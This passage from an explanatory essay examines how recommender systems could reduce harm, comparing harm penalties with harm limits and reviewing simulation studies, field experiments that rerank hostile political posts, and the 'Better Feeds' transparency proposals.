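An obvious way to change the formula is to subtract harm from engagement. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, prove that this may have no effect. In their model, the recommender never shows anything harmful. The user either clicks on a recommendation or looks elsewhere on the internet, where some of the content is harmful. The company maximises

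Objective = P(click) − λ × P(harm)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the company cares about harm compared with clicks. Let h be the chance that a user who looks elsewhere chooses something harmful. Then

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × h

and substituting this into the objective gives

Objective = (1 + λh) × P(click) − λh

If the user's tastes never change, h is constant, so the objective rises whenever clicks do. The company would make the same recommendations with λ at 100 as with λ at zero, even though it could truthfully say that its objective included harm.

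But what people watch can change what they want to watch next, and then h depends on the recommendations. The model describes both tastes and items as lists of numbers, and each choice pulls the user's tastes towards the chosen item:

New tastes = β × inherent tastes + α × chosen item + (1 − α − β) × current tastes

In the main simulations, a user's new tastes after a harmless film were a weighted average of the film (50%), their current tastes (35%) and their inherent tastes (15%). The model averages over the choices a user might make. After enough rounds, the user's tastes settle at a point that depends on what the company recommends.

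The table compares two invented films, both harmless, with λ set to 1. For simplicity, changes in taste don't affect the chance of a click.

| | Violent thriller | Heist comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 60% | 55% |
| h at the start | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of harm at the start | 8% | 9% |
| **Objective at the start** | **0.52** | **0.46** |
| h once tastes have settled | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of harm once tastes have settled | 12% | 4.5% |
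| **Objective once tastes have settled** | **0.48** | **0.505** |

A company that ignores changing tastes recommends the thriller, which gets more clicks and at first keeps more people away from harmful films. In the long run, the comedy is the better recommendation, because the thriller gives viewers a taste for violence, and those who look elsewhere then choose harmful films more often.

Repeatedly updating the estimate of people's tastes does not solve the problem. Chee and colleagues studied a procedure that finds the best recommendations for a user's current tastes, works out where those tastes will settle, and starts again. Each round treats h as fixed, so the penalty has no effect on which recommendations the procedure chooses. They prove that the result can fall short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large amount. A company that retrains its recommender every night on the previous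 day's clicks may be doing something similar. Chee and colleagues' own method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would affect both clicks and long-run tastes, and adjusts the recommendations accordingly.

This method was tested in simulations based on real film ratings, with 100 films and 100 users in each of five genres and λ set at 100. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or drug use. In all five genres, the method produced a higher click rate and a lower rate of harmful choices than a recommender that assumed fixed tastes. For science fiction, the click rate was 81% compared with 75%, and the rate of harmful choices was 3.7% compared with 5.4%.

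These results show that a recommender can reduce harm without losing clicks, but only for simulated viewers whose tastes change at rates the researchers chose. A real company would have to measure how its recommendations change people's tastes. Such effects are hard to predict, as with the sleep reminders that raised late-night use. The definition of harm is also crude, since many adults enjoy violent films without being harmed.

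### Why a limit protects users better than a penalty

The result for fixed tastes applies only when the harmful content is outside the feed. If the feed contains scams, subtracting points for expected losses changes the order of posts immediately. But a penalty lets the company accept more harm if the extra revenue is large enough. In this invented example, a company chooses among three versions of a feed, and all figures are in thousands of dollars a day.

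| Version | Advertising revenue | Users' fraud losses | Revenue minus losses | Revenue minus losses if ad prices double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 10 | 90 | 190 |
| Moderate | 125 | 20 | **105** | 230 |
| Loose | 145 | 50 | 95 | **240** |

With a penalty of $1 for every dollar that users lose, the company chooses the moderate version. When ad prices double, it switches to the loose version, and users lose an extra $30,000 a day even though the scams are no less harmful. If the company instead had to keep fraud losses below $25,000 a day, it would choose the moderate version at either price.

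A penalty inside a ranking formula, unlike a fine or a refund, doesn't take money from the company or give any to the victims. Economists might defend it anyway because it selects the version with the largest combined benefit to the company and its users, so the company could repay the victims and still gain.

A limit on harm has a different weakness, because the company ignores any harm below it. It would replace the moderate version with one that earned another $1,000 a day and cost users another $4,000, as long as the harm stayed within the limit. Adding a penalty for harm below the limit avoids this. It also matters what the company limits. In Facebook's "bad for the world" tests, the company in effect limited lost sessions rather than harm, and it reduced harm only as far as that limit allowed.

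Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply a limit to each recommendation separately. They simulated an app that suggests restaurants, parks and other outings to 250 people over 60 days. One rule allowed a suggestion only if the outing was likely enough to be worth the trip. Another rule blocked suggestions that were likely to be much worse than the best outing available. If no outing satisfied the rule, the app suggested nothing.

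Ordinary recommendations left 39.7% of the simulated people worse off than if they had chosen for themselves, and either rule reduced this to about 31%. A very strict rule did not help, because an app that had to be 90% sure of a benefit never suggested anything. The simulated people behaved as the researchers assumed, so the study is evidence that such limits can work in principle, not that they would help real travellers. Under these rules, the app made no suggestion on 45% to 62% of occasions, up from 33%, so a company that earned a fee per booking might lose many of those fees.

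### Counting the buyer's benefit

Shops can put a money value on the customer's benefit more easily than social networks can. Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022), in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, propose that a shop should maximise the combined benefit to buyer and seller. All three worked for Criteo, an advertising company. The buyer gains the consumer surplus and the seller receives the price, so the price cancels out:

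(Willingness to pay − price) + price = willingness to pay

The shop then ranks each item by the chance of a sale multiplied by the customer's willingness to pay. This resembles the hotel formula with w set to 1, except that it uses the seller's revenue instead of profit.

Because the price cancels out, the formula doesn't distinguish a bargain from a poor deal. Suppose a shopper would pay $65 for a brass lamp that costs $60, and $62 for a steel lamp that costs $40. If both are equally likely to sell, the shop recommends the brass lamp, although the steel one would leave the shopper $17 better off. In practice, the steel lamp's lower price would make a sale more likely, so the shop might recommend it instead. But a shop that had estimated what each customer would pay could also use those estimates to raise its prices. As long as people still bought, the combined benefit would be the same,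 with more of it going to the shop.

A more useful part of the proposal is that it credits a recommendation for the difference between the best option a shopper knew about beforehand and the best one they know about afterwards. Recommending a phone that someone was already about to buy adds nothing, so the shop couldn't count the sale as a success for its recommender.

Heymann and colleagues tested their method on simulated shoppers because real sales records don't show the most that someone would have paid. A shop would have to estimate this maximum from what people bought and at what prices so, like any measure based on sales, its estimates wouldn't reflect any regret people felt after buying.

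### Moving hostile political posts down the feed

Outside researchers have tested some alternatives on real feeds, not just in simulations, by using browser extensions to reorder posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, did this for 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four of them. After three days of normal use, the extension changed people's feeds for a week, moving flagged posts far down for some and showing more of them to others.

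The extension deleted nothing. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that the team wanted to avoid concerns about censorship.

People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The final version of *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, November 2025) rounds both effects to two points. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger, by about 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by almost 4. A survey the day after the experiment found no clear difference in emotions, so this benefit may not last long after people stop scrolling.

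The 2024 version found no significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect would be small. However, people who saw fewer flagged posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group (38% lower), and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96% (16% lower). Chance could explain these differences, but a company could not rule out a substantial loss of engagement based on this experiment.

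### Bridging and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Bridging-based ranking favours content that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans approve of a post attacking a senator, while 55% of each party approve of a post about flood repairs. If the two parties are equally large, the attack has the higher average approval, 60% against 55%. A simple bridging rule would instead score each post by the lower of its two approval rates, so the flood repairs post would win by 55% to 30%. X's Community Notes feature uses a more complex version of this idea to decide which user-written corrections to display. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than comments that appealed to one side.

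*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested bridging and related ideas on Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension changed what 9,386 American volunteers saw between September 2024 and February 2025. The study compared five new rankings, three of them chosen through a competition, with the platforms' own.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
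|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowers posts and comments with insults or outrage | −0.042 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes about the parties | Not significant |
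| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |
| **All five combined** | | **−0.027** |

Polarisation was measured as how much better people felt about their own party than about the other one. The combined effect on this gap was about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale. The researchers tested about ten outcomes, so even if none of the effects were real, there was roughly a 40% chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The result is more credible because all five estimates were in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect.

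Stray and colleagues found no effect of the new rankings on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings accounted for most of the decline. People may have found the news upsetting, or missed posts that the new material had replaced. The ranking that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones looks more promising, because it reduced polarisation without a significant decline in people's experiences.

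The effect on engagement differed between platforms. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X, although Diverse Approval reduced time there. If X wants people to stay longer, its own ranking could have done better, and the company could have reduced hostility without reducing time spent. The drop on Facebook is consistent with a feed already tuned for engagement, since almost any change to such a feed will lower engagement.

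A platform that adopted one of these rankings for everyone might see larger effects, because the extension worked only on computers and writers had no reason to change their posts for a few thousand volunteers. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 completed the final survey, so those who remained were unusually persistent, although dropout did not differ clearly between the groups. Google's Jigsaw unit, whose software scored the posts for the two Uprank Bridging versions, paid for part of the work.

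### The "Better Feeds" proposals

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, propose rules that would encourage companies to make such changes without dictating a formula. The 16 experts reject the idea that people must choose between a feed tuned for engagement and a chronological one, which rewards accounts that post constantly. They want recommenders to serve "long-term value", meaning what users would want on reflection. A company could not demonstrate long-term value with clicks alone and would need evidence of what users say they want, from settings or surveys for example. Under the main proposals, a platform would have to:

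- publish its data sources, the approximate weights in its formula, its measures of long-term value and the metrics by which it judges its product teams;
- offer everyone a feed designed for long-term value and give minors that feed by default, or a non-personalised one if it doesn't know what serves them;
- run a long-term holdout on a frozen version of the product for at least 12 months, start a new one every year, and publish audited comparisons with other users.

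The metrics for product teams could be especially revealing, because employees whose pay depends on sessions have a reason to defend features that raise sessions. Auditors would need to check these metrics, since a company might publish one set and use another. The weights would reveal less because, to protect trade secrets, a company would only have to disclose which quarter of the list each weight fell in. Raising X's reply weight from 5 to 20 put the jibe back above the orchid tip, but both values might fall in the top quarter, in which case the disclosure would not show the change.

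The published comparisons would cover retention, surveys of users' experiences and measures of harm or benefit such as well-being. If a year of changes had raised engagement but left users less satisfied, the public would be able to see that. A company could make its current product look better by neglecting the frozen version, for instance by not retraining its models, so Moehring and colleagues want auditors to inspect both versions.

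A more basic limitation is that these holdouts measure only what changed during the year. If a feed was already keeping teenagers awake in January, the frozen version would keep them awake too, and the comparison would show no harm. To detect that harm, the company would also need a group with a different kind of feed. All the groups would have to be large, because ranking changes seldom shift broad measures such as well-being by more than 0.05 standard deviations.

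### Letting users or outside software decide

If people could set their own rankings, nobody else would have to define harm for them, but on most platforms at most a few percent of people use any ranking control apart from following accounts. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when the counts were shown by default, while 35% left them hidden when they were hidden by default. A company can therefore offer a protective setting that is off by default and be confident that almost nobody will use it. However, one platform at the workshop had increased the use of controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them.

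Organised groups can also misuse controls by reporting or blocking posts they want to suppress. Some platforms respond by capping the influence of these signals, and some have considered scoring the reliability of each user's reports.

Outside software could offer people a ready-made alternative. The extensions in the two field experiments were working prototypes, but they could not change phone apps and mostly rearranged posts that the platform had already selected. To show people more hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. Their extension also delayed the feed's first load by about three seconds, though Stray and colleagues later reduced the delay to half a second. Both extensions sent people's feeds to an outside server, which raises privacy concerns because a feed may include friends' posts.

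### What would make a company adopt them?

Companies have a commercial reason to adopt quality ratings that raise retention, or a ranking that keeps people on X for longer. They have also changed their ranking formulas for sensitive subjects. In 2021, Facebook stopped using the likelihood of comments or shares as a reason to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop ranked political and health posts differently from other posts.

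Some changes would cost a company money, but perhaps less than it has accepted losing before. In the field experiment, Facebook lost 22 seconds a day, less than a fifth of the two minutes it gave up by showing fewer viral videos, although the experiment covered only computers. Zuckerberg could approve a loss of that size, but a safety team that had to show no fall in sessions could not. If a change would cost more than managers will accept, a company needs outside pressure, such as the fines for each scam ad that made Meta verify advertisers in Taiwan.

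The objection that someone must define harm is strongest for political speech. The eight features Piccardi and colleagues used are a careful attempt at a neutral standard, but a party that relied on hostile posts could still object that a platform was suppressing its message. Toxicity is also an imperfect measure of what hurts readers, since hiding toxic posts made some people feel lonelier and more depressed. People would disagree less about whether to count money lost to fraud as harm, or an evening that someone says they regret. But both field experiments concentrated on politics, and neither tested a ranking designed to reduce fraud or the time users regret spending.
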